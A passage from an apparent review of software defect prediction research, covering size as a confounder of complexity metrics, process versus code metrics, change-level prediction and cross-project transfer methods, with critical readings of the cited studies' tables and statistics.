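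Evanco also argues that adding size can produce models that are misspecified and internally inconsistent. Adding size does change what the other weights mean. With lines of code in the model, the weight on the number of methods describes a class that gets more methods without getting longer, so its methods must be shorter. A designer who thinks about adding a method would usually expect the class to get longer.

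A team that only wants to rank modules can ignore the causal question and check whether complexity and size together predict new defects better than size alone. But the question matters if the team wants to reduce defects. When McCabe's programmers split a function that exceeded the limit of 10, each new function was shorter as well as simpler. If shorter functions are less error-prone, splitting has a benefit that an analysis controlling for size would leave out. But two short functions may just share the defects that one long function would have had. Defect counts per module would fall in either case, so they can't be used to tell whether the code improved.

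### Studies with more systems

Later researchers tested more metrics on more code, and most agreed that size explains much of what the metrics predict. Tahir and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues (2014) studied six open-source systems and found that size influenced the link between most class metrics and faults. Like El Emam and colleagues, Zhou's group recommended controlling for size. In a doctoral seminar abstract, Lalouche (2017) notes that most of the hundreds of proposed metrics correlate with size, and asks whether they offer any substantial benefit over counting lines. Gil and Lalouche found in the same year that metrics may lose their predictive power once size is held constant. On new projects, ranking modules by length alone also rivals many elaborate defect-prediction models.

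Chowdhury and colleagues are more optimistic. They reproduced the critics' result that a metric appears useful because it correlates with size. But when they put size and a metric into the same regression, the metrics still added information. Nesting depth worked better for short methods than for long ones, because it hardly varies among long methods. However, they were predicting how often and how much a method changed, and programmers change code for many reasons besides fixing defects.

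Tahir and colleagues used mediation analysis on 23 Java systems to split each metric's link with defects into a part that runs through size and a direct part that remains when size is held constant. The table shows the results for the number of defects in two of the larger systems, Mylyn and Xerces. Fan-in is the number of classes that use a given class, and fan-out is the number that it uses. If the share that runs through size is above 100%, the direct part was slightly negative.

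| Metric | Mylyn: share through size | Mylyn: direct link significant | Xerces: share through size | Xerces: direct link significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response for a class | 102% | No | 65% | Yes |
| Weighted methods per class | 114% | No | 87% | No |
| Lack of cohesion in methods | 113% | No | 89% | No |
| Coupling between objects | 78% | Yes | 63% | Yes |
| Fan-in | 77% | No | 70% | Yes |
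| Fan-out | 54% | Yes | 62% | Yes |

In every row, more than half of the link runs through size. Tahir and colleagues still concluded that size consistently acts as a mediator only for coupling, because they used an unusual rule that counted size as a mediator only when the direct link was also significant. In Mylyn, the entire link between response for a class and defects runs through size. Statisticians usually call this complete mediation, but under this rule it counts as evidence against mediation.

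Coupling passed the test in 13 of the 23 systems, so in at least 13 systems size did not fully explain its link with defects. A metric could fail the test because size explained the whole link, because size explained none of it, or because there was no link. The summary counts don't distinguish these cases, so they are poor evidence that size rarely matters.

### Applications that mix code and prompts

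By 2026, Xu and colleagues were screening new metrics by controlling for size. They studied applications in which a language model does part of the work, so instructions in ordinary English sit alongside the code. A prompt rule such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask for clarification" works much like an IF statement, but no code metric counts it. They computed 52 metrics, 11 traditional and 41 new, for 118 components from 18 open-source repositories. A component is a piece of code, typically a class, that connects a prompt to the tools the model can use.

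They had no defect records, so they used three signals from each project's version history: the number of parts of a component that programmers had fixed at least twice, the number of different months in which the component was changed, and the number of people who changed it. A metric passed if it had a significant partial correlation with each of the three after controlling for the logarithm of lines of code. They used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, so extreme values have less influence.

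Only ten metrics passed: seven new ones, response for a class, and two of Halstead's counts. The table shows examples of metrics that passed and failed.

| Metric | Average correlation before control | Average after control | After control, repeated fixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Halstead difficulty | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Halstead volume | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
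| Response for a class | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Share of prompt instructions that are conditional | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Places where the code calls the model | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Attributes that store memory or state | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the drop in cyclomatic complexity's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. In their data it had a correlation of 0.87 with lines of code, so it could add little beyond size. But the old metrics did better on repeated fixes, the outcome closest to defects, than their averages suggest. Cyclomatic complexity kept a correlation of 0.19 with repeated fixes, just above the significance threshold of 0.18, and had no link with the number of months or people. Halstead's difficulty measure showed the same pattern more strongly.

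The strongest of the new metrics did better still. Xu and colleagues say this is because the new metrics count the distinct things a component has to manage, such as prompts, memory stores and model calls, rather than its length. Two 200-line components can differ greatly in that count. By Shepperd's argument, though, a count of prompts or attributes also measures a kind of size that lines of code capture badly. The metrics may predict maintenance work partly because a component with more parts has more to fix.

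Age is another possible confounder. People have had more time to change an older component, and it may also have accumulated more features. The main test controls only for code size, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of design.

Xu and colleagues also tested the metrics on 20 components from six other repositories. Attributes that store memory again had a partial correlation of 0.40, and a count of all attributes reached 0.44, while the correlations for cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's measures turned negative. But with 20 components, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so neither of the two best results is significant on its own. The number of calls to the model, the second-best metric in the main study, was not among the four metrics that still had a positive correlation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to newer frameworks,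 which wrap such calls in other functions where their tool doesn't find them.

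## Does a file's change history predict defects better than its structure?

A file's change history usually predicts defects better than its structure does, if the project has a long enough history. Most new defects come from new work, and version history records where programmers have been working. Structural metrics change much less in response to that work. *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2013) gives the example of a programmer who replaces a C function that copies a limited number of characters with one that has no limit. The edit can introduce a serious bug without changing any code metric, but the version history records who edited the file and when.

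Researchers use the term "process metrics" for numbers taken from a file's change history. These include churn, the number of commits (saved sets of edits), and the number of people who made them.

### Faults in a telephone switching system

Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, studied 1.5 million lines of code from a telephone switching system, which a few hundred developers had changed about 130,000 times. The code was in 80 modules, each a collection of files. They used the data available on each module at the end of March 1994 to model the number of faults reported in it over the next two years. Eighteen modules had no faults and four had more than a hundred each.

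The number of past changes predicted faults much better than length did. Faults were roughly proportional to changes. If two modules had the same number of changes but one had code that was a year older on average, the older one had about a third fewer faults. The table compares four models on a measure of error that allows for the greater variability of modules with many faults.

| What the model uses | Error |
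|---|---|
| Faults in the previous two years | 757.4 |
| Number of changes and age of the code | 697.4 |
| Number of changes, age and length | 696.3 |
| Every change, weighted by size and recency | 631.0 |

Adding length to the change-history model reduced its error by only 1.1. To test whether this was chance, Graves and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets in which length had no effect, and 86% of them showed a larger reduction. They could also predict nearly all the complexity metrics, including McCabe's and Halstead's, almost perfectly from length. Modules that were unusually complex for their length had no more faults than expected from their change history.

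The best model gives each module i a score for fault potential by adding up the changes that touched it:

$$e_i = \sum_{m} e^{-\alpha (t - T_m)} \log L_m$$

Here t is the current time in years, T_m is when change m happened, L_m is the number of lines it added or deleted, and α controls how quickly old changes lose weight. The best value of α was 0.75, so a change loses about half its weight in a year. A 100-line change made today adds 4.6 to the score, and the same change made a year ago adds 2.2.

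The value of α was not stable, however. When Graves and colleagues modelled only the middle year of the same two-year period, the best value was 12. A three-month-old change keeps 83% of its weight at the first value but only 5% at the second. They also scored the models on the same faults used to fit them, so the errors don't measure how well the models predict new faults. The model based on past faults needed very little fitting, which puts it at a disadvantage in the table. Even so, the difference between it and the model with changes and age could have been due to chance.

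### Absolute and relative churn

Nagappan and Ball used churn to explain defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines, in Windows Server 2003. They compared the original release with its first service pack, which contained 45 million lines in 2,465 binaries. A model with absolute measures, such as the number of churned lines and changes, explained only 5% of the variance in defect density, while one with eight relative measures explained 81%.

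If programmers have added or changed 100 of a file's 400 lines, its absolute churn is 100 and its relative churn is 0.25. In a 10,000-line file, the same 100 lines would still give an absolute churn of 100, but a relative churn of 0.01. Relative churn therefore distinguishes rewriting a quarter of a file from making a small edit to a large one.

But this comparison favours relative churn, because defect density is also divided by size. If the imaginary file has two defects at either length, its defect density is 5 per thousand lines at 400 lines and 0.2 at 10,000. That is a fall by a factor of 25, the same as for relative churn. If many files of different lengths all had 100 churned lines and two defects, relative churn would correlate perfectly with defect density, even though the amount of churn would not help predict the number of defects.

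The shared denominator probably doesn't explain the whole 81%. The fraction of a binary's files that had changed doesn't involve lines of code, and it had a rank correlation of 0.87 with defect density, although the number of files is still a rough measure of size. Nagappan and Ball also fitted the model to two thirds of the binaries and predicted defect density in the rest. Over four random splits, the correlation between predicted and actual density ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. This makes overfitting unlikely, but it doesn't address the shared denominator, which is also present in the held-out binaries. A better model would predict the number of defects, with churn and size as separate variables.

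### Scattered changes

Hassan (2009), in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, argued that the pattern of changes matters as well as their number. When programmers change many files in a short period, they find it harder to keep track of the current state of the system, and they make mistakes. Hassan measured this scatter with Shannon entropy, divided by its maximum so that it ranges from 0 to 1:

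$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The number of files is n, and p_k is the share of the period's changes that fall in file k. With four files, H is 0 if all the changes fall in one file and 1 if they are spread evenly. If the files receive 10%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the changes, H is 0.84.

Hassan then gave every file a score based on the entropy of the periods in which it had changed. The most successful version assigned each file the full entropy of each of those periods and gave older periods less weight. Hassan excluded bug fixes from the entropy, so the metric could not be just another measure of past bugs.

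Hassan tested the scores on six large open-source systems, using the second and third years of each project's history to predict the number of bug fixes in each directory in the fourth and fifth years. The table shows how much the scores reduced squared error compared with a count of past changes or a count of past faults.

| System | Compared with past changes | Compared with past faults |
|---|---|---|
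| NetBSD | 36% lower | 34% lower |
| FreeBSD | 33% lower | 1% lower (not significant) |
| OpenBSD | 23% lower | 22% lower |
| Postgres | 40% lower | 10% lower (not significant) |
| KDE | 42% lower | 38% lower |
| KOffice | 18% lower | 15% lower |

Some of this improvement may come from giving older periods less weight, not from entropy. The counts of past changes and past faults weighted old and recent events equally. When older periods kept their full weight, Hassan's best entropy score still beat the count of changes in five systems, but it significantly beat past faults only in OpenBSD. A fairer test would give old events less weight in all three predictors. Hassan didn't test any code metrics, because earlier studies had found that past changes and past faults predicted faults better than code metrics did.

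### Why code metrics keep flagging the same files

Earlier direct comparisons of code and process metrics had mixed results. Rahman and Devanbu report that Moser, Pedrycz and Succi (2008) found that process metrics predicted defects better on three releases of Eclipse, while another team found similar AUROCs for both on a Java middleware system. Most such studies used cross-validation on a few projects.

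Rahman and Devanbu instead trained models on one release and predicted defects in the next. They used 85 releases of 12 open-source Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, with average sizes from about 120,000 to 530,000 lines. They compared 54 code metrics, covering size, complexity and class design, with 14 process metrics. The process metrics included commits, lines added and deleted, the number and experience of the developers, and the activity in other files changed at the same time.

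Process metrics predicted defective files better than code metrics did with all four learning algorithms that Rahman and Devanbu tried. Code metrics did fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but adding all 54 of them to the process metrics did not significantly improve prediction. When they used a model to predict releases up to five steps ahead, both kinds of metric seemed to get slightly worse, but the decline was not statistically significant. They later describe code metrics as less stable, which this test doesn't support. Both kinds did worse on other projects, and the drop was larger for code metrics.

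They attribute the difference to how little code metrics change between releases. They ranked the files in each release by each metric and correlated the ranks with those in the next release. The correlation was generally about 0.96 for code metrics. The median for process metrics was below 0.5, although a few, such as the experience of a file's main author, were nearly as static as code metrics. A model given almost the same inputs for every release will give almost the same outputs, and the models based on code metrics did largely repeat the risk scores they had learned from the training release.

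Repeating old predictions can catch the files that keep having defects, but Rahman and Devanbu found that these files tend to be larger and to have fewer defects per line than files that have only just become defective. Suppose a 2,000-line file has two defects in every release, and a 100-line file has its first defect. The large file has one defect per thousand lines and the small one has ten. A reviewer who follows the code metrics reads the large file again and may never reach the small one.

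This probably isn't the whole explanation. Process metrics also ranked the repeatedly defective files higher than code metrics did, and a model that keeps flagging the same files should do well on those. Rahman and Devanbu tested their idea by comparing the five most static process metrics, which had an AUROC of about 0.8, with sets of five less static ones, which had AUROCs above 0.9. But the most static metrics mostly describe who wrote the file and how experienced they are, while the less static ones describe recent activity. Recent activity may predict defects better for reasons unrelated to how much a metric varies.

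The comparison may also favor process metrics unfairly. Rahman and Devanbu label a file as defective if a bug fix modified it. A bug fix is itself a commit, and they don't mention excluding fixes from their commit counts for each release. If the counts and the fixes cover the same period, every defective file has at least one commit by definition. Hassan, like Graves and colleagues, avoided this by taking the history from before the period in which he counted faults.

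*Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, which covers hundreds of projects, reports an even larger gap. Process metrics had a median AUROC of 0.95 and a median recall of 98%, compared with 0.54 and 44% for code metrics. An AUROC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing and far below the 0.8 that Rahman and Devanbu found, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. The paper also reports that the importance of individual metrics changes dramatically when researchers analyse hundreds of projects instead of a few.

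### Predicting whether a single change introduces a defect

Just-in-time defect prediction scores each change when a programmer submits it. A prediction about a whole file can come too late to be useful. If a model flags a file a year after someone broke it, that person may have forgotten why they made the edit, and a reviewer still has to find the faulty lines.

Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, tested this on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 measures in five groups:

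| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | How many files the change touches, and how evenly it is spread over them |
| Size | Lines added and deleted |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect |
| History | How long ago someone last changed the same files |
| Experience | How much work the programmer has done before |

On average, the models had an accuracy of 68% and found 64% of the changes that introduced defects. *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, 2015) lists the share of defect-introducing changes in the six open-source projects, which ranges from 5% in Mozilla to 37% in Bugzilla. Labelling every change in those six projects defect-free would be 79% accurate on average, so the models' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

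Flags from such a model would also often be wrong. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 changes introduce defects, about the rate in the two Eclipse projects on the list. With 68% accuracy and 64% recall, the model would catch 96 of them and raise 266 false alarms, so about one flag in four would be right. The flags can still be useful, since checking one small change takes much less effort than checking a file. The accuracy and recall figures are for models trained and tested on the same project, and change-level models rarely do well on other projects without special preparation.

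In the open-source projects, a change was riskier if it touched more files or fixed an earlier defect, and less risky if nobody had changed the same files for a long time. In the commercial projects, wider changes were riskier in the ordinary analysis but less risky once Kamei and colleagues accounted for the effort of reviewing them. This may be because a wide change often has more lines to review, so its risk per line can be lower even when its total risk is higher.

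Structure can also help at this level. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) added features to existing models, some from the development workflow and some from the syntax tree, which represents code as nested constructs. The new features improved predictions in all six projects, including in tests that respected chronological order. Syntax-tree features were among the three most important in five of the six. They describe how a change altered the structure, not the structure of the whole file, so they vary from one release to the next.

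*Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng et al., 2021) found that a simple model based on the number of lines added rivalled deep neural networks. For a single change, lines added is both the simplest measure of churn and a baseline for size, since a larger change gives a programmer more chances to make a mistake.

### Is churn partly a measure of size?

A file's churn is partly tied to its size. A file's length is the number of lines ever added to it minus the number deleted, so a long file must have had a lot of churn at some point. Long files also contain more code that might need changing. Hassan's directory scores have a similar problem, because they add up the scores of all the files in a directory, so directories with more files tend to score higher.

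But recent churn also contains information that length doesn't. In the telephone system, the number of changes fitted faults much better than length did, and adding length barely improved the fit. Rahman and Devanbu found the same when predicting defects from one release to the next. Process metrics predicted better than code metrics that included lines of code, and adding lines of code to the process metrics didn't help significantly. If churn were only a noisy measure of length, we would expect length to predict defects at least as well.

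Churn may instead measure how much work people have done on a file. If every change had the same chance of introducing a fault, faults would be proportional to the number of changes, which is close to what Graves and colleagues found. A file with many changes would then have more faults because there were more opportunities for mistakes, not because it was especially difficult to work on. Hassan's entropy and the measures that Kamei and colleagues used are more interesting because they could show that some changes are riskier than others of the same size. To establish that, researchers would need to compare changes with similar numbers of lines, just as they compare modules of similar length when they test complexity.

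Structure may still cause defects even if process metrics predict them well. Programmers may need several attempts to get each edit to a tangled module right, and each attempt adds to the module's churn and may introduce new faults. The number of changes would then mediate the effect of structure on defects. Length could also cause faults this way, by giving programmers more code to change. Graves and colleagues' data can't distinguish these possibilities from one in which length and complexity have no effect.

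Process metrics also need a change history. Graves and colleagues left out two modules that didn't exist at the start of their prediction period and suggested using complexity metrics from design documents for such cases. A new file has a structure but no past changes, and the same may be true of a reasoning trace, which a model normally writes only once.

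## Do defect predictors work on projects they were not trained on?

Defect predictors usually perform worse on projects they were not trained on, and it is hard to know in advance how much worse. Several repairs help, but in studies up to 2019 most of the repaired predictors did no better than ranking a project's modules by length. This matters because the teams that most need a predictor often have no defect records, either because their project is new or because they never tracked its bugs. These teams can try cross-project prediction, which means training a predictor on other projects and using it on theirs.

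### Early tests

Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006), in *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, studied failures after release in five Microsoft systems. Complexity metrics correlated with failures, but no single set of metrics predicted them best in all five systems. The researchers also reported that a predictor built on one project can work on a similar one, which leaves open how similar the two must be.

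In 2009, Zimmermann and four colleagues published a much larger test, *Cross-project defect prediction*. They collected 28 data sets from 12 systems, eight from Microsoft and four open-source. Each predictor used six metrics: four measures of churn, cyclomatic complexity per line, and pre-release bugs per line. They trained on one data set and tested on another for all 622 valid pairs, leaving out cases such as training on a later version of Eclipse and testing on an earlier one. They counted a prediction as a success if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 predictions (3.4%) succeeded.

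This standard is demanding even for predictors tested within a single project. Zimmermann lists six kinds that other researchers had tested this way, and only two, based on churn and on the structure of the organisation, had both precision and recall above 0.75. The one based on code complexity had a precision of 0.79 but a recall of 0.66, so it would have failed. The 3.4% figure therefore exaggerates how much performance predictors lose when applied to another project. The 622 pairs also overlap heavily, since the same 12 systems appear repeatedly, some in several versions.

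In the most puzzling result, defect prediction between two web browsers worked in only one direction. A model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. But a model trained on Internet Explorer missed 96% of the defective modules in Firefox, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04.

Zimmermann and colleagues then looked for features of a pair of projects that make success more likely, such as a shared programming language or the same kind of users. They ran 375 statistical tests, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. No feature raised precision, recall and accuracy together. Sharing a programming language, for example, went with higher accuracy but lower recall. This is probably because some models flag more modules than others, which raises recall but lowers accuracy when most modules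 have no defects.

### Why a predictor fails on a new project

Suppose a team trains a predictor on project A, which has 1,000 files, 200 of them defective. The predictor flags every file with a cyclomatic complexity above 20. It flags 200 files, and half of them are defective. The team then uses the same rule on project B, which also has 1,000 files. The table shows what happens if B differs from A in one of three ways.

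| Project | Files flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| B, if every file scores twice as high | 600 | 25% | 75% |
| B, if it has a fifth as many defects | 200 | 10% | 50% |
| B, if a tool wrote the complex files | 200 | 5% | 5% |

If B's programmers put twice as much into each file, a score of 40 in B indicates the same risk as a score of 20 in A. The rule trained on A then also flags 400 files of ordinary risk in B. A rule trained on B, with a cut-off of 40, would flag too few files in A. Different score ranges can therefore make a predictor work when moved from one project to another but not in reverse. This may explain the browser results, since the Internet Explorer model flagged fewer than a tenth as many Firefox modules as were defective, but Zimmermann does not establish the cause.

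Real projects can differ in file size by much more than a factor of two. In Kamei and colleagues' 2015 study of changes in 11 open-source projects, the typical change touched files with 77 lines in Columba, an email program, and 2,524 lines in Gimp, an image editor.

If B has the same range of scores but a fifth as many defects, complex files are still four times as likely as the others to be defective, so the model ranks files as well as before. But its precision falls from 50% to 10%, and any probabilities it gives are about five times too high. Precision can also rise if defects are more common in the new project. A model that Kamei and colleagues trained on Mozilla, where 5% of changes introduce defects, had a precision of 0.14 on Mozilla and 0.73 on Rhino, a JavaScript engine where 44% do. The model was no better at telling good changes from bad ones on Rhino, where its AUROC was 0.77,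 compared with 0.80 on Mozilla.

In the last row, B has the same range of scores and the same number of defects as A, but files with the same score have a different risk of being defective. A reliable tool generated most of B's complex files, and people wrote the simple ones by hand. Only 5% of the flagged files are defective, compared with 24% of the rest, so the team would do better to read the unflagged files. Nobody can detect this from the metrics alone, whether in a software project or in a new model's reasoning traces, so the team has to find some of B's defects first.

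Kamei and colleagues may have found a case of this kind. A model trained on Bugzilla had an AUROC of 0.38 on Maven-2, so it usually gave a sound change a higher risk score than a defective one. A different defect rate can't cause that, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of defective changes. Differences in the metrics' ranges still could, because they can change the ranking when a model combines several metrics.

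### Training on similar modules

The simplest fix is to train only on modules that resemble those in the new project. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues tested this in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction* (2009), using seven NASA projects. They treated each project as a separate company because different contractors had written them. They used 19 code metrics, including size, McCabe's and Halstead's, and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each metric as independent evidence and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

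Without any repair, a model trained on the other six projects found far more defects than one trained on local data, but mostly because it flagged more modules overall, both defective and sound. Median recall rose from 75% to 97%, while the false alarm rate, the share of sound modules flagged, rose from 29% to 64%. Turhan and colleagues showed these results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none of the groups could accept so many false alarms.

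To filter the training data, they took each module in the new project and found the ten modules in other projects with the most similar metrics. They pooled these neighbours, removed duplicates, and trained on a random 90% of what was left. The method needs the new project's metrics but none of its defect records. The table gives median recall, then median false alarm rate.

| Project | Local data | All other projects | Filtered neighbours |
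|---|---|---|---|
| CM1 | 80%, 33% | 98%, 91% | 82%, 44% |
| KC1 | 82%, 35% | 94%, 60% | 65%, 24% |
| KC2 | 82%, 26% | 94%, 67% | 79%, 25% |
| KC3 | 80%, 21% | 81%, 27% | 65%, 18% |
| MC2 | 67%, 36% | 83%, 71% | 56%, 31% |
| MW1 | 50%, 26% | 90%, 68% | 68%, 33% |
| PC1 | 62%, 28% | 99%, 94% | 77%, 48% |

If a predictor flags modules at random, its recall equals its false alarm rate, so the gap between the two is a rough measure of skill. On CM1, the gap is 7 points when the predictor is trained on all the other projects, 38 when it is trained on filtered neighbours and 47 when it is trained on local data. Filtering widened the gap in six of the seven projects, and local data gave a wider gap than filtered neighbours in six of the seven. Results were broadly similar on three Turkish projects, which control a washing machine, a dishwasher and a refrigerator.

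Filtering mainly addresses differences in the range of metric values between projects, because it removes training modules unlike any in the new project. It doesn't adjust for a different defect rate. It also can't show whether similar-looking modules carry a different risk, because it uses no defect data from the new project.

Turhan and colleagues also asked how much local data a team needs. In five of the seven NASA projects, models trained on 100 local modules did as well as those trained on more. The other two projects needed 200 or 300. They estimate that a team could build and test 100 modules in about two to four person-months, so they recommend using filtered data from elsewhere until the team has enough of its own. However, they drew their 100 modules at random from finished projects, and the first 100 that a new team writes may be less typical.

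### Rescaling the metrics

Instead of discarding training data, a team can rescale it. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed a simple way in 2009, which Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) describe in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*. It takes logarithms and then shifts each project's values until the medians match:

$$x' = \log(1+x) - M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{ref}}$$

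Here x is a module's score on some metric, M_own is the median of log(1 + x) in the module's own project, and M_ref is the same median in a reference project. (The formula as printed has the signs of the medians the other way round. That would push the projects further apart, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose the median complexity is 12 in project A and 24 in project B, where every file scores twice as high. After taking logarithms, a file that scores 20 in A is 0.48 above its project's median, and a file that scores 40 in B is 0.49 above its own, so a rule learned on A can treat the two files alike. This rescaling removes almost all of the effect of the doubled scores, but it doesn't account for B's defect rate. If a tool wrote B's complex files, the rescaled rule would still flag the wrong ones.

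Nam and colleagues went further in 2013 with transfer component analysis, which learns new features from all the metrics together that make the two projects as similar as possible. It can therefore correct differences that matching one metric at a time would leave, such as size and complexity being more closely correlated in one project than in the other. Kamei and colleagues report that an extended version significantly improved predictions across eight open-source projects. But it too aligns only the metrics, without using any of the new project's defects, so projects that look alike after alignment can still differ in how many defects they have and which modules contain them.

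Rescaling assumes that both projects have the same metrics, and often they don't. For example, NASA's data sets and the collection that D'Ambros and colleagues used share only one metric, lines of code. In *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction*, Nam and Kim match metrics whose values have similar distributions, even if the metrics measure different things. They keep the most informative 15% of the source project's metrics and compare each with every metric in the new project. One way they do this is with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a test of whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. They then drop poor matches and choose the set of pairs with the highest total score.

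On 28 data sets, about 68% of the resulting predictions were better than within-project ones or statistically comparable to them. A "comparable" result is easy to get here, because several of the data sets have fewer than ten defective modules, too few to show any but a large difference. The same value can also more easily mean a different risk under this method, since two metrics can have similar distributions and measure unrelated things. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) tested five such methods against two standards for a satisfactory prediction, found that few of the predictions met them, and concluded that the methods still need much improvement.

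### Twenty-four methods on the same data

By 2015 researchers had published about 50 papers on cross-project prediction, but differences in data and scoring made their results hard to compare. Herbold and colleagues therefore replicated 24 methods on 86 software releases from five public collections. When they tested on one release, they removed all other versions of the same project from the training data.

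The first test used Zimmermann's standard of at least 0.75 on precision, recall and accuracy. On 10 of the 86 releases, at least one of the 24 cross-project methods met it, and nine of those releases had fewer than 100 modules. Models trained and tested on the same release met it on 13. The best cross-project methods each met it on four releases, and so did flagging every module as defective. Flagging every module gives perfect recall, and its precision and accuracy both equal the share of modules that are defective, so it meets the standard whenever that share is at least three quarters, as in one release of Xalan where it was 99%.

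A looser standard, with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.5, gave similar results. Within-project models met it on 19 releases, the best cross-project method on about 19, and flagging everything on 18. Whether a predictor meets either standard depends so heavily on the defect rate that neither is a good measure of its skill.

Herbold and colleagues also ranked the methods on four scores, including AUROC, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that some methods with better averages had worse ranks. A programming mistake in the statistical test had caused this. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) gives the corrected ranking. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's standardisation was still first, although it was one of the oldest and simplest methods. Pooling all the other projects without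 any repair ranked above 17 of the 24 methods.

The table shows the average AUROC in three of the collections, using the classifier that ranked best overall for each method.

| | AEEEM (5 projects) | NETGENE (4 projects) | RELINK (3 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the project | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Standardisation | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Filtered neighbours | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Other projects pooled, no repair | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

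When a defect predictor is applied to a project it was not trained on, the loss in performance ranges from almost nothing in the AEEEM dataset to most of the predictor's advantage over guessing in the NETGENE dataset. No correction method is best on every dataset, since plain pooling beats standardisation in RELINK. The within-project figures are somewhat too high because they come from cross-validation, so the real gap is probably smaller.

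Herbold and colleagues report that standardisation outperformed within-project prediction on the four scores combined. However, the AUROCs above favour within-project prediction in all three collections. The other scores depend on the model's cut-off, and the within-project models did worse on them because they tended to flag too few modules. For a team that reads modules from the top of a ranked list, the within-project model would usually have been more useful.

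Herbold and colleagues' comparison was too limited to be a fair test of Nam and colleagues' alignment. The method requires a calculation on a table with one row and one column for every training module, which they could complete within a day only for RELINK. Its AUROC there was 0.69, lower than that of plain pooling.

### Ranking by size alone

Ranking modules by size requires no training, so it can't pick up patterns from one project that fail in another. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* (Zhou et al., 2018) compared such rankings with published cross-project models and found that they did as well as or better than most of the models, including many of the newest. One ranking puts the largest modules first because they tend to have the most defects. Another puts the smallest first because they tend to have more defects per line, which matters to a team that considers the effort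 of reading code.

This fits the earlier evidence that size accounts for most of what complexity metrics predict within a project. It also follows from how transfer fails, because ranking modules by size within the new project is not affected by a different range of metrics or a lower defect rate. The ranking fails only if large modules in the new project are not the risky ones, and a model trained elsewhere would usually fail then too.

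Ranking modules by size doesn't show how many are defective or where the team can stop reading. A trained model gives probabilities, but they are unreliable if the new project has a different defect rate. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing every new cross-project model with the size rankings. If a model can't beat them, the team has gained nothing by collecting other projects' defect data.

### Predicting risky changes in other projects

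Kamei and colleagues tested whether predictors of risky changes transfer any better. They trained a model on each of their 11 projects and tested it on each of the other ten, which gives 110 pairs. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and trained it on equal numbers of risky and safe changes. The table shows the AUROC for five of the projects.

| Tested on | Its own model | Best of the ten others | Worst of the ten others |
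|---|---|---|---|
| Columba | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Gimp | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Maven-2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Mozilla | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ruby on Rails | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

For each of the 11 projects, at least one model trained on another project performed within 0.10 of the local model, and usually within 0.05. But a team without defect records can't tell which model that is. A model's performance on its own project doesn't help them choose, since it had almost no correlation (0.04) with its performance on other projects.

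Kamei and colleagues tried several ways around this. One was to choose the most similar project, judging by how its metrics correlate with each other or by facts such as its programming language and intended users. Others were to pool the changes from all ten other projects or to average the predictions of ten separate models. Pooling gave 85% to 96% of the local model's AUROC, and averaging gave 85% to 99%. Restricting either method to similar projects did not improve it significantly, so they advise using all the available data. Herbold and colleagues' result for plain pooling is consistent with this advice.

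These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the local model has an AUROC of 0.80, guessing achieves 63% of its performance. A pooled model with 85% of the local model's performance has an AUROC of 0.68, so it keeps only 60% of the local model's advantage over guessing. A pooled model with 96% keeps 89% of that advantage.

Kamei and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between local models and the best pooled ones, but with 11 projects they could easily have missed a real difference. They had also dropped all six measures of file history and programmer experience, because a new project has no records to compute them from. A team with its own history could use those measures, so local models may have a larger lead in practice. The tests also ignored dates, so a model could be trained on changes made to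 Perl in 2013 and tested on changes made to Columba in 2002.

One of the attempts by Kamei and colleagues failed badly. It used a method from Zhang and colleagues, who had built a "universal" predictor in 2014 from 1,398 projects. The method groups projects with similar metrics and replaces each value with its rank within the group, on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues reported that their predictor rivalled within-project models at predicting defective files. When Kamei and colleagues applied the method to code changes, it gave only 56% to 84% of the AUROC of local models, and the low end is worse than guessing. They suggest that 11 projects are too few to form reliable groups. If so, the number and variety of training projects may matter more than the method of adjustment, though their study can't separate the effect of the training projects from the effect of predicting changes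 instead of files.

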